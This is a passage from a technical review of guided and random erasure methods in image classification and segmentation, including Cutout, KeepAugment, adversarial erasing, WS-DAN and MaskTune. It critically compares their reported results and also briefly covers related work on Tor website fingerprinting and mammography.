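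One reported advantage of guidance is that, on VGG-16 with batch normalisation, a guided square covering 6% of the picture did as well (75.06% accuracy) as a random grid hiding half of it (75.02%). But accuracy with no hiding was 74.95%, so the two masks may be equal only because neither had much effect.

### What hiding patches does in theory

Oh and Yun's proof shows why random hiding can help a network learn rarer features. In their model, each picture consists of P patches and has one of two labels. One patch contains a feature that identifies the class, drawn from a set of common, rare and extremely rare features. For cats, the face might be common and the tail rare. Another patch contains strong random noise (the dominant noise), with a faint trace of a common feature from either class. The other patches contain weaker background noise. A two-layer network computes a value for each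 patch and adds up the values.

The network can fit a training picture by learning its feature or by memorising its noise. Early in training, its response to a feature grows in proportion to the number of pictures that contain it, while its response to a noise patch grows in proportion to the patch's squared length. This is the same competition as between the weak cue and the accidental pebble in the two-cue example. Oh and Yun choose the frequencies and noise levels so that the speeds of learning have this order, from fastest to slowest:

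common features, dominant noise, rare features, background noise, extremely rare features

With ERM, the network quickly learns the common features, then fits the other pictures by memorising their dominant noise. The loss on those pictures is then small and their gradients almost vanish, so the rare features remain unlearned even after very long training. The network classifies every training picture correctly but does no better than chance on new pictures with rare or extremely rare features.

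Cutout hides C of the P patches at random, which removes the dominant noise from some copies. In those copies, the rare feature only competes with background noise, and the network learns it faster. Extremely rare features are slower to learn than background noise, and there are too many background patches to hide them all. If ρ_R and ρ_E are the shares of pictures with rare and extremely rare features, the test accuracies are approximately:

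- ERM: 1 − ½(ρ_R + ρ_E)
- Cutout: 1 − ½ρ_E
- CutMix: 1

For shares of 15% and 5%, this gives 90%, 97.5% and almost 100%.

At the minimum of CutMix's loss, by contrast, every patch in the training pictures of a class contributes the same amount to the output, however rare the feature or strong the noise. Oh and Yun prove that training can get close to this minimum, where the network has learned even the extremely rare features but has also memorised the noise. They warn that memorising noise could reduce performance on real pictures.

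Each picture in the theorems has a single feature patch, so the theorems only concern learning the face from some cats and the tail from others. Equal contributions from every patch therefore don't show that a network uses several cues in the same picture. The dominant noise also differs from a shortcut like the meadow, because it doesn't predict the label.

Cutout also sometimes hides the feature. With eight patches and two hidden, which the assumptions allow, it removes the feature from a quarter of the copies. It removes the dominant noise but keeps the feature in about 21%. The theorem states that the network fits all the masked copies, so it must memorise noise to fit those without the feature. Oh and Yun suggest that a method that detects and removes the noise more precisely could do better. In their model, the best patch to hide is therefore irrelevant to the label, whereas guided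 erasure targets the evidence for the label.

Their check on real pictures is consistent with the theory but is weak evidence for it. They trained a ResNet-18 on a tenth of CIFAR-10 and looked up a published score for each picture it misclassified, where lower scores mean harder pictures. The average score was 0.687 with ERM, 0.679 with Cutout and 0.670 with CutMix. They take this as a sign that Cutout and CutMix learn harder features. But any method that corrects the easiest mistakes first would also lower the average score of the remaining mistakes.

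### The opposite rule: protect the salient region

*KeepAugment* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2020) uses the attribution map to decide what not to hide. Gong and colleagues argue that hiding the most informative region can make a picture's label wrong or ambiguous, so the network trains on noisy labels, which is the problem of over-erasing. Their method takes the absolute gradient of the correct class's score with respect to each pixel and adds up the values in every possible square. It then draws random squares until it finds one whose total is below the 60th percentile of these totals, and hides that square. They call the Cutout version KeepCutout.

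Kumar, Mileo and Bendechache (2024), in *KeepOriginalAugment*, object that protecting the salient region while altering everything else creates an artificial difference between the two. They resize the salient region, paste it into a random one of the eight areas around its original position, and allow changes to both the region and the rest of the picture. Half of the training pictures stay unaltered. Their combination with Cutout is KeepOriginalCutout. The accuracies on CIFAR-10, in %, are:

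| Method | ResNet-18 | ResNet-110 | Wide ResNet-28-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutout | 95.6 | 94.8 | 96.9 |
| KeepCutout | 96.1 | 95.5 | 97.3 |
| KeepOriginalCutout | 96.6 | 95.1 | 97.1 |

KeepCutout is better than Cutout on all three networks, but the Cutout baseline for the ResNet-18 is low. DeVries and Taylor reported an error of 3.99%, or 96.0% accuracy, and Oh and Yun obtained 96.05% with the same network and size of square. Compared with those figures, KeepCutout has almost no advantage on the ResNet-18, though its 0.4-point advantage on the Wide ResNet remains. KeepOriginalCutout beats KeepCutout only on the ResNet-18. KeepCutout also doubles the ResNet-18's training time, from 19 to 38 seconds per epoch, though computing the map on a smaller copy of the picture reduces this to 24 seconds.

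Gong and colleagues also compared the two methods using squares of different sizes. With a side of 8 pixels, plain Cutout was slightly better than KeepCutout, 95.3% to 95.1%. KeepCutout led by 0.5 points at 16 pixels and by 0.7 at 24. This supports the noisy-label argument for large squares, which can cover most of an object. It also suggests that hiding part of the salient region is harmless or even useful when enough of the object stays visible. More recent work, such as *IPF-RDA* (2025), also addresses the risk of mislabelled pictures, and tries to preserve the information that identifies the class without making the altered pictures too similar.

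All these comparisons use intact test pictures. In the two-cue calculation, protecting the salient region makes the classifier drop the weak cue. If training hides the weak cue in some pictures but never the strong one, the weights must satisfy 3w₁ ≥ 1, and the smallest weights that do are w = (1/3, 0). The classifier then ignores the weak cue, which plain training gave a weight of 0.1. If the strong cue is the meadow, KeepAugment keeps the meadow in view and hides parts of the cow. A higher score on ordinary photographs would not reveal this, because the meadow is still a reliable sign of a cow in them.

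## Erasing step by step: Adversarial Erasing for object segmentation

Semantic segmentation assigns a class to every pixel of a picture. Networks normally learn it from pictures in which people have outlined each object, and outlining is slow and expensive. Weakly supervised segmentation uses only labels that name the classes in a picture, such as "dog". A common approach is to train a classifier on these labels, compute its class activation maps, and treat the highlighted pixels as makeshift outlines. A second network then learns segmentation from these outlines.

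The outlines are usually too small, because the classifier can reach a low loss from a dog's head alone. Stammes, Runia and colleagues (2020) note in *Find it if You Can* that this problem is most common with animals such as cats, horses and sheep, whose fur identifies them less well than their heads or feet.

The standard benchmark is PASCAL VOC 2012, with 20 object classes plus background and 10,582 training images. For each class, the intersection over union (IoU) is the number of pixels in both the predicted and true regions, divided by the number in at least one of them. The mIoU is the mean IoU over the 21 classes. If a dog covers 100 pixels, marking only its 30-pixel head gives an IoU of 30%, while marking the whole dog and 50 pixels of lawn gives 67%. A method can therefore score higher by covering more of the object, even if it also marks some background.

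### The procedure

Wei, Feng and colleagues (2017), in *Object Region Mining with Adversarial Erasing*, enlarge the outlines by erasing in rounds:

1. Train a classifier on the current pictures and their labels.
2. Compute a class activation map for each label of each picture.
3. Select the region with the highest values, using a 20% cut-off from earlier work on such maps.
4. Replace that region with the mean pixel value of the training set.
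5. Go back to step 1 with the altered pictures and the same labels. Stop when the classifier can no longer fit them well.
6. Merge the regions from all rounds into one outline per object.

In the paper's example, the first classifier highlights a dog's head. After the heads are erased, the next classifier highlights the body. A separate saliency detector, which finds conspicuous objects of any class, identifies the background pixels. The method ignores pixels that have two class labels or no label.

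Each round after the first trains only on pictures with the earlier regions erased, which deliberately replaces one cue with another. The whole dog appears only in the merged outline, which combines the maps of several classifiers. Li, Wu and colleagues (2018) likewise note in *Tell Me Where to Look* that each single network in this kind of method still highlights only the most discriminative region.

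### Where the evidence runs out

Wei and colleagues recorded the training loss in each round. They also trained a segmentation network on the regions merged up to that round and scored it on the validation pictures:

| Round | Training loss at convergence | mIoU (%) | IoU for background (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 0.05 | 44.9 | 82.6 |
| 2 | about 0.08 | 49.5 | 82.2 |
| 3 | about 0.10 | 50.9 | 78.5 |
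| 4 | about 0.15 | 48.8 | 74.4 |

Two rounds of erasing raised the mIoU by 6 points, and a third lowered it by 2.1. Wei and colleagues attribute the drop to over-erasing. They explain that once most of the object is gone, the classifier has to recognise the class from the object's surroundings, which the procedure then adds to the outline. They therefore kept only the first three rounds, counting the initial one without erasing.

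This is the clearest record of a classifier running out of new evidence on the object, but only the segmentation score shows the turning point. The training loss rises by 0.03, 0.02 and 0.05 from the second round onwards, which indicates that each remaining region is harder to use, but not when that region stops being part of the object. Memorisation can also keep this loss low. The background score fell by 3.7 points in the third round, while the average was still rising, which suggests that some of the surroundings entered the outlines before the fourth.

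The turning point also differs between classes. The score for cars rose in every round, from 29.2% to 59.0%, while the scores for buses and chairs fell in every round. The score for sheep peaked at 69.7% in the second round and had dropped to 55.9% by the fourth. Half of the 20 object classes had their best score in the first or second round, so stopping after the third was too late for them. Wei and colleagues suggest choosing the number of rounds separately for each picture. *Knowledge Transfer with Simulated Inter-Image Erasing for Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation* (2024) still lists the lack of a stopping rule as the main weakness of these methods, which can therefore erase too much or too little.

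A new region can contain the same cue as the erased one. In one of Wei and colleagues' pictures, the first map covers the body of the cow on the right, and after that region is erased, the next map covers two cows on the left. This helps segmentation, but the classifier may have recognised all three cows by their hides.

### Keeping the map off the background

*Self-Erasing Network for Integral Object Attention* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) gives trains as an example of the failure. Trains usually stand on rails, so once the train is erased, a classifier may label the rails "train". The paper's network is designed to prevent this by dividing the first map into three zones. Cells above 70% of the map's maximum form the attention zone, cells below 5% form the background zone, and the cells in between may contain the rest of the object.

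Two further branches of the network use these zones. One branch sets the features in the attention zone to zero and reverses the sign of those in the background zone, but keeps the label. Hou and colleagues expect the contrast to make the middle zone stand out. The other branch receives only the background zone and is trained to predict that no object is present. At each location, the final map takes the larger of the values from the first map and the sign-reversing branch's map.

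In the ablation, this network reached an mIoU of 57.3%, compared with 56.1% for ACoL, an earlier network that erases features without a background zone. Setting the background features to zero instead of reversing their sign gave 55.8%, so the gain depended on the reversal. The gain of 1.2 points is modest, and the ablation has only one figure per version, with no measure of variation between training runs.

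The background zone also comes from the classifier that needs correcting. If that classifier doesn't use the rails, they score below 5% and the network learns that rails alone don't mean "train". If it already uses them, they score too high to enter the background zone. In the worst case, the classifier recognises boats by the surrounding water, so the boat could fall into the background zone and the second branch would learn to predict "no boat" where there is one. The method can therefore stop a map from spreading to new context, but it can't remove context that the first classifier relies on.

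### Penalising what the mask leaves behind

The Guided Attention Inference Network (GAIN), from Li and colleagues, makes the map itself trainable. It computes a Grad-CAM map A for class c, turns it into a soft mask M, and blanks the masked region of the picture x to give x′. The mask is

M = 1 / (1 + exp(−ω(A − σ)))

Here σ is the cut-off and ω sets how sharp it is. The same network then processes x′, and training minimises

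classification loss on x + α · (mean score for the true classes on x′)

with α = 1. Unlike data augmentation, GAIN trains the network to give the erased picture a low score for "dog". The intention is that the map grows until nothing recognisable lies outside it.

The network can also reduce this loss by responding less to whatever the mask leaves visible. In the two-cue example, plain training gave the weights (0.3, 0.1). If the mask covers the strong cue, the erased picture still scores 0.1. Changing the weights to (1/3, 0) lowers that score to 0 and keeps the intact picture's score at 1, so a classifier that no longer uses the weak cue satisfies both parts of the loss.

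Lee, Kim and colleagues (2019) raise a related objection in *FickleNet*. They argue that a classifier responds mainly to strong activations, so hiding only the most telling parts may be enough to confuse it. Likewise, in the two-cue example, the score falls from 1 to 0.1 while the weak cue is still fully visible, so little of the loss remains to expand the map.

With the same segmentation method, GAIN's maps raised the mIoU on the validation pictures from 50.7% to 55.3%. Wei and colleagues' full system, which adds a training stage to refine the outlines, reached 55.0%. When Li and colleagues also trained the maps on 1,464 pictures with human outlines, the score rose to 60.5%. However, Lee and colleagues list 62.5% for an ordinary segmentation network trained directly on about that many outlined pictures, so guiding the map was a less effective use of the outlines.

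FickleNet hides features at random. At each position of a sliding window, it drops 90% of the surrounding features. It repeats this 200 times per picture and combines the resulting maps. The mIoU rose as more features were dropped, from 58.8% with 30% dropped to 61.2% with 90% dropped. The segmentation method it builds on had reached 59.0% with maps from an ordinary classifier. As with Cutout, random hiding competed strongly with hiding guided by a map.

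### Two networks with opposite aims

Stammes and colleagues use two separate networks. The localiser classifies intact pictures and produces the map. The adversary receives pictures from which the program has erased the localiser's map, and it learns to classify them under the original label. The localiser minimises

classification loss + α · (adversary's score for the erased class) + β · (average value of the map)

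Training alternates between the two networks every 200 steps. This addresses Lee and colleagues' objection, because the adversary learns to use the weaker evidence. If the localiser hides just the head, the adversary learns to recognise the body and its score rises, so the localiser has to cover the body too. But the adversary can also learn to recognise rails, which rewards the localiser for covering them. The last term discourages this by penalising large maps.

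Stammes and colleagues varied α and trained the networks six times at each setting. Precision is the share of marked pixels that belong to the object, and recall is the share of the object's pixels that the map covers (all figures in %):

| α | Precision | Recall | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.3 | 58.2 | 41.4 |
| 0.01 | 57.8 | 60.9 | 42.5 |
| 0.05 | 54.8 | 68.1 | 43.9 |
| 0.1 | 52.7 | 69.3 | 42.9 |

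Much as in Wei and colleagues' rounds, more pressure to erase at first adds mostly parts of the object, then mostly other things. Between the last two settings, recall rose by only 1.2 points while precision fell by 2.1. The final drop in mIoU is about as large as the standard deviation at α = 0.1, so the peak in mIoU is less certain than the fall in precision.

Adding the adversary to an existing segmentation system raised its final mIoU from 60.7% to 62.8%. Birds gained 7.4 points and cats 10.4, as one would expect if the old maps had covered only the head. Potted plants fell from 37.8% to 15.4%, and tables, sofas and chairs also lost accuracy. This may be because indoor objects share their surroundings, so the adversary can use the room as evidence. The area penalty limits the spread on average, but it doesn't distinguish an object from the things that usually appear with it.

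The adversary, not the localiser, trains on erased pictures under the original label, as in data augmentation, but Stammes and colleagues use the localiser afterwards. Even if the adversary learns a second cue, the localiser's predictions need not depend on it.

### Erasing with pseudo labels

Kang, Cha and Lee (2024), in *Improving Weakly-Supervised Object Localization Using Adversarial Erasing and Pseudo Label*, work on the related task of drawing a box around the object. They erase parts of the classifier's grid of class scores instead of parts of the picture. The erased parts are those where a predicted object map reaches 0.8, and the image keeps its label. They also generate pixel labels from that map and add a loss based on them. Values of at least 0.4 count as object, values up to 0.1 count as background, and the loss ignores the rest. Two other losses, from the method they build on,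 penalise evidence for the class outside the object map and limit the map's area.

On pictures of 200 bird species, a prediction counts as correct if the species is right and the box has an IoU above 50% with the true one. The baseline scored 69.77%, and using the pixel labels raised this to 70.41%. An erasing loss confined to the predicted object made almost no difference (70.46%). A second erasing loss, which left everything outside the erased region visible, raised accuracy to 71.28%. The gain is small but consistent, since all tested settings with both erasing losses scored at least 70.66%.

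The second erasing loss added only 0.20 points to the accuracy of the boxes alone. Much of its 0.82-point gain may therefore come from naming more species correctly, which would be encouraging for guided erasure as data augmentation. But this loss also left the background visible, so the network could have learned either another part of the bird or the habitat behind it. The pixel labels don't show which, because they come from the network's own map and include its mistakes.

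### How the methods compare

The segmentation scores below are mIoU on the validation and test pictures of PASCAL VOC 2012, grouped by the type of segmentation network:

| Method | Training signal for the hidden version | VGG-16, validation / test | ResNet-101, validation / test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Erasing, Wei and colleagues | label kept | 55.0 / 55.7 | – |
| GAIN, Li and colleagues | score pushed down | 55.3 / 56.8 | – |
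| Self-Erasing Network, Hou and colleagues | label kept; "no object" for background alone | 61.1 / 60.7 | 63.1 / 62.8 |
| FickleNet, Lee and colleagues | label kept, random hiding | 61.2 / 61.9 | 64.9 / 65.3 |
| End-to-end adversarial erasing, Stammes and colleagues | label kept for the adversary, score pushed down for the localiser | – | 62.5 / 63.0 |

The differences don't isolate the effect of erasing, because the methods also turn their maps into outlines in different ways, and the first four use saliency detectors while Stammes and colleagues don't.

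Erasing was no longer the leading approach by 2020. Stammes and colleagues list RRM, a method without erasing, at 66.3% on the validation pictures, and a network trained on full human outlines at 84.6%. These figures are too old to rank today's methods, but work on erasing has continued. Simulated inter-image erasing, described in a 2024 paper, adds object information from a second picture, which weakens the map on the first, and then trains the weakened and ordinary maps to match. The stated aim is to extend incomplete maps without spreading them further once they cover the object.

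### Covering the object and recognising it from each part

All these segmentation scores measure area, so a high score means that the outline covers the dog, but the dog's label may still depend on its head. Wei and colleagues also merge the regions outside any classifier. Their second-round network suggests that the bodies carry enough information to fit most training labels, but it is a different network from the one that used the heads. A missing-cue test would show a single classifier new pictures with only the head or only the body visible.

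Li and colleagues came closest to such a test. Classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC often recognise boats by the water, so they collected 50 pictures of boats without water and 50 of water without boats. The correct answer to the second set is "no boat":

| Classifier | Ordinary validation pictures | Boat without water | Water without boat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 83% | 42% | 30% |
| GAIN | 90% | 48% | 62% |
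| GAIN with 78 outlined boats | 94% | 84% | 84% |

The plain classifier labelled 70% of the pictures showing only water as "boat". GAIN reduced this to 38%, but recognition of boats without water rose by only 6 points, or three pictures out of 50. Li and colleagues explain this by saying that the network had learned to use the boat and the water together, so it predicted "boat" less often when the boat was missing. If so, the wider map reflects two parts that the network combines, and neither is a reliable cue alone. This can't be seen from accuracy on ordinary pictures, which still rose by 7 points.

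Recognition of boats without water improved greatly only when people outlined boats in some of the training pictures. With 78 outlines, the classifier recognised 84% of these boats and labelled only 16% of the water pictures "boat". It had largely switched from using the water to using the boat, which is right for this task, but the information about which to use came from the outlines.

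## Dropping one part at a time: WS-DAN in fine-grained recognition

Fine-grained recognition means telling apart members of one broad category, such as bird species, car models or types of aircraft. It suits guided erasure because a bird's head, wings, breast and tail can each help identify the species, and a photograph often hides some of them. A classifier that depends on the breast fails on a bird that faces away, even though the wings are fully visible.

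The task also makes over-erasing more likely. Hu, Qi and colleagues (2019), in *See Better Before Looking Closer*, note that different species can look almost the same, and that the colours of the head can usually identify a bird. If two species differ only in the head, a picture without the head no longer shows which of the two it is, and a classifier can easily memorise such pictures when it has little training data. CUB-200-2011, a standard collection of bird pictures, has 5,994 training pictures for 200 species, about 30 each.

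### A map for each part

Hu and colleagues' Weakly Supervised Data Augmentation Network (WS-DAN) learns a separate attention map for each of many parts, using only the species labels. A convolutional network produces N feature maps. At each grid cell, WS-DAN computes M weighted sums of the N feature values, which gives M attention maps, A₁ to A_M. In the main experiments, M is 32.

The next step, bilinear attention pooling, uses each attention map to summarise one part of the picture:

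fₖ = average over all cells (i, j) of Aₖ(i, j) · F(i, j)

Here F(i, j) is the list of N feature values at cell (i, j). If map k is high on the wing and near zero elsewhere, fₖ describes the wing. The classifier receives all M descriptions as a table with M rows and N columns.

So far, nothing makes map k mark the wing in every picture. WS-DAN therefore adds a loss that penalises the distance between fₖ and a centre cₖ, which follows the average description of part k during training:

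L = Σₖ ‖fₖ − cₖ‖²

cₖ ← cₖ + β(fₖ − cₖ)

The number β sets how fast the centre moves. The loss is small if fₖ is similar in all pictures, which is easiest when map k marks the same part each time. Minimising this loss completely would also remove the differences between one species' wing and another's, so it has to be balanced against the classification loss.

These maps differ from attribution maps such as Grad-CAM because map k shows where the network finds a certain part, but not how much that part contributed to the score for the correct species. WS-DAN therefore doesn't identify the strongest cue.

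### Cropping and dropping

For each training picture, WS-DAN picks one of the M maps at random and rescales it to run from 0 to 1:

A*ₖ = (Aₖ − min Aₖ) / (max Aₖ − min Aₖ)

It then makes two altered copies:

- Attention cropping draws a box around all locations where A*ₖ is above 0.5 and enlarges the contents of that box.
- Attention dropping sets all pixels where A*ₖ is above 0.5 to zero and leaves the rest of the picture as it was.

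Both copies keep the species label, and the network trains on them together with the original. Rescaling gives every map a peak of 1, even if its part is out of sight. When the bird faces away, the breast map still removes something, probably whatever looks most like a breast.

WS-DAN hides parts of the image only during training. At test time, it averages the M maps to find the whole bird, enlarges that region, classifies it, and averages the resulting probabilities with those from the full image.

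### How much of the gain belongs to dropping

Hu and colleagues added the components one by one on the bird pictures. The mIoU measures how well the located region overlaps with the actual bird:

| Version | Accuracy (%) | mIoU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, the underlying network | 83.7 | – |
| With part maps and pooling | 86.4 | 38.4 |
| Part maps and random dropping | 86.7 | 45.8 |
| Part maps and attention dropping | 87.4 | 59.1 |
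| Part maps and random cropping | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Part maps and attention cropping | 87.8 | 58.7 |
| Part maps and both attention methods | 88.4 | 62.0 |
| All of these, with the second look at test time | 89.4 | – |

Attention dropping added 1.0 point without cropping and 0.6 points with it, between a tenth and a fifth of the total gain of 5.7 points. The part maps and their pooling contributed the most, 2.7 points, before WS-DAN altered any images.

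Guided dropping was 0.7 percentage points more accurate than random dropping, or about 40 of the 5,794 test pictures. Hu and colleagues report one figure per version and don't show how much results vary between training runs, so the size of this advantage is uncertain. The result still differs from Fong and Vedaldi's ImageNet comparison, where guided squares did no better than random ones. One possible reason is that Fong and Vedaldi always aimed near the highest-scoring region, while WS-DAN varies the part it drops. Hu and colleagues also argue that random masks often miss a small bird or cover it entirely, which could be another reason.

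Accuracy also rose with the number of maps, from 86.6% with 4 maps to 88.3% with 16 and 89.4% with 32, then stayed there with 64. However, every extra map gives the classifier another description to use, so the plateau at 32 doesn't mean the network uses 32 cues.

The complete system was also more accurate than Inception v3 on cars (94.5% against 90.8%), aircraft (93.0% against 87.4%) and dogs (92.2% against 88.9%). Hu and colleagues tested the components separately only on birds, so dropping may account for a different share of the improvement in these other categories.

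### Hiding one part or showing only one

In the two-cue calculation, erasing each cue in turn made both contribute equally. Choosing a part map at random and erasing the region it marks extends this to many cues, but hiding one part out of many does little to make the classifier use more cues, because all the other parts remain visible.

Suppose the head is a cue of strength 3 and four other parts have strength 1 each. With plain training, the minimum-norm classifier gets a contribution of 0.69 from the head and 0.08 from each of the others. If training hides each part in turn, each of the five contributes 0.25. A picture without the head then scores 1 instead of 0.31, but a picture that shows only the tail scores 0.25.

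Attention cropping erases more of the image than attention dropping. A tight crop around the tail removes the head, the wings and most of the background, so in this model each part has to contribute 1, enough to be sufficient alone. This may be why cropping added more accuracy than dropping, 1.4 points against 1.0. But cropping also enlarges the part and reveals finer detail, and the ablation doesn't separate this effect from that of the erasure.

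The calculation assumes that each map covers one complete cue. Some cues, such as plumage colour, extend over several parts, so no single drop hides them. The water around a duck may also stay visible in every dropped copy, so the network can rely on it. Hu and colleagues add that different maps may mark similar parts, which dropping is meant to discourage.

The reported accuracies come from ordinary test pictures. Birds in these pictures take many poses, so some parts are naturally out of view. This makes the gain slightly better evidence that the classifier uses a second cue than a gain on centred, fully visible objects would be. Testing whether the classifier can manage without its main cue would require hiding the head in new pictures.

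### Erasing only the most active map

*Progressive Co-Attention Network for Fine-Grained Visual Classification* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2021) describes a network that always erases the most active region instead of a random part. The network takes two pictures of the same species, compares their feature maps and reweights them. This is meant to strengthen features that both birds share, but the published formula applies a softmax to the negative similarities, which gives the largest weights to the least similar pairs of feature maps.

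The erase module averages each reweighted feature map over the grid and selects the one with the highest average. It enlarges this map to the size of the picture and sets the picture's pixels to zero wherever the map exceeds a threshold. The network learns to classify the original features, the reweighted features and the erased picture under the same label. A further loss pulls pictures of the same species towards a common centre.

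Because the program reselects the map during training, the mask can move to the wing once the beak no longer produces the strongest response. The mask resembles the opponent in Globerson and Roweis's deletion game, while training on the original picture as well keeps the classifier using the beak. But the map with the highest average activation may not contribute most to the label. A moderate response to leaves all over the picture can average higher than a sharp peak on the beak.

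In an ablation with a ResNet-50 on the bird pictures, adding the erase module raised accuracy from 87.9% to 88.3%, a gain of about 23 test pictures. The loss with the common centre raised accuracy more, from 86.8% to 87.9% without the erase module. Zhang and colleagues didn't compare their mask with a random one, so the 0.4-point gain from erasing may not depend on guidance. Their Grad-CAM pictures show the highlighted area spreading from the beak to the wings and claws, but this comparison has the same weakness as other comparisons of map size.

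### Masking network traffic

Attention dropping also works on data other than pictures. *Attack Smarter* (Yuan, Zou and Cheng, 2025) adapted it to website fingerprinting, where an eavesdropper tries to infer which pages someone visits through Tor, a network that encrypts and reroutes traffic. The eavesdropper can't read the packets but can see their direction. Each trace is a sequence of 10,000 numbers, with +1 for an outgoing packet and −1 for an incoming one.

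As in WS-DAN, a randomly chosen attention map marks the segments to keep or hide. The masking threshold varies between 0.2 and 0.5, so the mask is often larger than WS-DAN's. Hidden packets are set to 0, the same value used to pad short traces.

On 700 web pages, Yuan and colleagues measured the mean average precision, which is high when the network ranks the visited pages above the others:

| Training | Mean average precision (%) |
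|---|---|
| No augmentation | 36.25 |
| Random cropping and masking | 35.20 |
| Attention cropping | 38.12 |
| Attention masking | 41.03 |
| Attention cropping and masking | 41.88 |

Masking helped more than cropping here, unlike with birds. It added 4.8 points alone and 3.8 on top of cropping. The random version reduced the score, but it isn't a matched control, because Yuan and colleagues prepared the randomly altered traces in advance and mixed them into the training set, whereas the guided versions followed the network's maps during training.

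A trace can contain up to five pages, and the network has to name them all. A mask may therefore over-erase by hiding all the traffic from a page that is still in the label. Masking still raised the score for every number of pages, from 39.45% to 43.32% for single pages and from 16.72% to 18.81% for five, though the five-page result comes from only 77 traces.

The single-page result is the most relevant to whether the network learns a second cue. In a trace with several pages, hiding one page's traffic can simply make the network learn the other pages better. With one page, any improvement must come from better use of that page's own traffic, although the network also trained on mixed traces. Yuan and colleagues left defences that pad or split the traffic for future work. Testing against them would show whether the network copes when its usual cues are missing.

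### Attention-Guided Erasing hides the opposite region

Despite its name, *Attention-Guided Erasing* (Panambur, Yu and colleagues, 2024) does the reverse of attention dropping. It uses the method to sort mammograms into four grades of breast density. The researchers first train a vision transformer without labels. Each of its six attention heads produces its own attention map, and one head's map mostly marks dense tissue. The program turns this map into a mask and erases everything outside it, keeping the tissue that the head attends to. In the general formula, M is 1 where attention is low.

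It is therefore most similar to attention cropping and KeepAugment. Its purpose is to stop the network from using other parts of the picture, such as the chest muscle and folds of skin, not to make it find a second cue. Even so, the erased region may contain evidence. Density is the proportion of dense tissue in the breast, so the label also depends on the fatty tissue around the dense tissue.

Panambur and colleagues measured the macro F1 score, which averages the F1 scores of the four grades with equal weight. The score was 0.559 without erasing, 0.569 with random erasing at its best setting and 0.591 with their method at its best setting. Random erasing did worse the more often they applied it, falling to 0.550 when it altered 80% of the training pictures. Their method stayed between 0.573 and 0.591 at all settings.

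The evidence for the advantage looks weaker than the reported p < 0.0001. An ordinary t-test on five runs with the published means and standard deviations gives a p of about 0.05 against no erasing and 0.10 against random erasing. The lowest grade also accounts for a quarter of the score, although it has only 20 of the 4,000 test pictures.

In a follow-up on five mammography tasks, *Attention-guided erasing for enhanced transfer learning in breast abnormality classification*, Panambur, Bhat and colleagues (2025) used validation scores to choose the attention head. For malignancy in complete contrast-enhanced images, the score rose from 0.608 without erasing to 0.641 with random erasing and 0.658 with their method. When masses filled the whole picture, there was little background to remove, and their method hardly changed the score (0.553 to 0.554). Random erasing lowered it to 0.547, which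 they attribute to the loss of the mass's shape and margins.

### Tests with real obstructions

Pictures of real obstructions test more directly whether a classifier can do without a part. They are expensive to collect and label, as *Deep Feature Augmentation for Occluded Image Classification* (2020) points out, so most studies paste artificial objects over the target. For *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion* (2024), Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues built a larger test from videos in which real objects block each other. It has 88,000 pictures in 23 classes, divided by whether the object is unobstructed, up to half hidden, or more than half hidden.

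Vision transformers were more accurate on the obstructed pictures than convolutional networks, and only modestly worse than people. Fences and leaves caused particular trouble, especially for convolutional networks. This kind of cover hides a little of every part, whereas attention dropping removes one part and leaves the others whole, so training with attention dropping may not prepare a model well for a bird behind twigs. Kassaw and colleagues' comparison includes CutMix but not WS-DAN, and it uses broad classes rather than species.

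*OASIC* (2026) addresses severe occlusion in fine-grained recognition at test time. It estimates which pixels belong to an obstruction, paints them grey, and then selects the classifier that suits the estimated amount of cover from a pool of fine-tuned ones. On the paper's score for performance under occlusion, this was 23.7 points better than fine-tuning on unobstructed pictures and 18.5 points better than training directly on obstructed ones. Training on obstructed pictures was therefore only 5.2 points better than fine-tuning on unobstructed ones.

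No single classifier in *OASIC* was best at every level of cover. Globerson and Roweis found something similar with handwritten digits, where a classifier trained to withstand too many deletions made more errors. The best amount to hide in training therefore depends on how much will be missing at test time, but WS-DAN's threshold is fixed at 0.5.

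## Masking what a trained model relied on: MaskTune

MaskTune takes a trained classifier, hides what it used most, and then trains it briefly on the masked pictures. WS-DAN instead hides a randomly chosen part while the network is still training. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues designed MaskTune to counter shortcuts without requiring anyone to identify them or label the pictures that contain them. They tested it mostly on pictures where the shortcut points to the wrong class.

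### The procedure

1. Train a classifier by ERM until it fits the training pictures.
2. For each training picture, compute an attribution map for the class that the classifier predicts. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues use XGrad-CAM, a variant of Grad-CAM.
3. Compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the values in that map, and mark every cell above μ + 2σ.
4. Enlarge the marked region to the size of the picture and set its pixels to zero.
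5. Fine-tune the classifier for one epoch on the masked pictures with their original labels, at a small learning rate, such as the last one used in step 1.

The fine-tuning uses no intact pictures, and the masks don't change during it.

Step 2 uses the predicted class instead of the label, which matters when the classifier gets a training picture wrong. If it calls a cow on sand "camel", the map marks the evidence for "camel", so the mask covers the sand and leaves the cow visible. With a map for the labelled class, the mask would have covered the cow.

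Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues also tried cut-offs at the mean and at one or three standard deviations above it. The two lower cut-offs removed a large part of the image, and the highest removed very little. With a cut-off of μ + 2σ, the mask can cover at most a fifth of the map's cells, because Cantelli's inequality limits the share of values that far above the mean to 1/(1 + 2²). If the values followed a bell curve, the mask would cover about 2% of the cells.

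### Why only one epoch

Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues found that fine-tuning for more than one epoch, or at a large learning rate, made the model forget the features it had learned by ERM. They give no figures, but the two-cue classifier shows one way this can happen.

Plain training gave that classifier the weights (0.3, 0.1). Masking sets the strong cue to zero, which makes the gradient for its weight zero too, so fine-tuning on masked pictures leaves w₁ at 0.3 and raises only w₂. When the masked pictures score 1, the weights are (0.3, 1), and the two cues contribute 0.9 and 1 to the score of an intact picture. This is almost the balanced classifier (1/3, 1), reached without erasing the weak cue. If fine-tuning on the logistic loss continues, however, w₂ keeps growing while w₁ stays the same. The strong cue's share of the score then shrinks, and the result approaches a cue swap.

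Real networks can also forget more directly. The same parameters help detect both the grass and the muzzle, so an update that improves muzzle detection can damage grass detection. The masked pictures contain too little grass to correct the damage. Fine-tuning briefly at a low learning rate limits the damage, but also limits how much the network can learn about the muzzle.

### Digits with coloured squares

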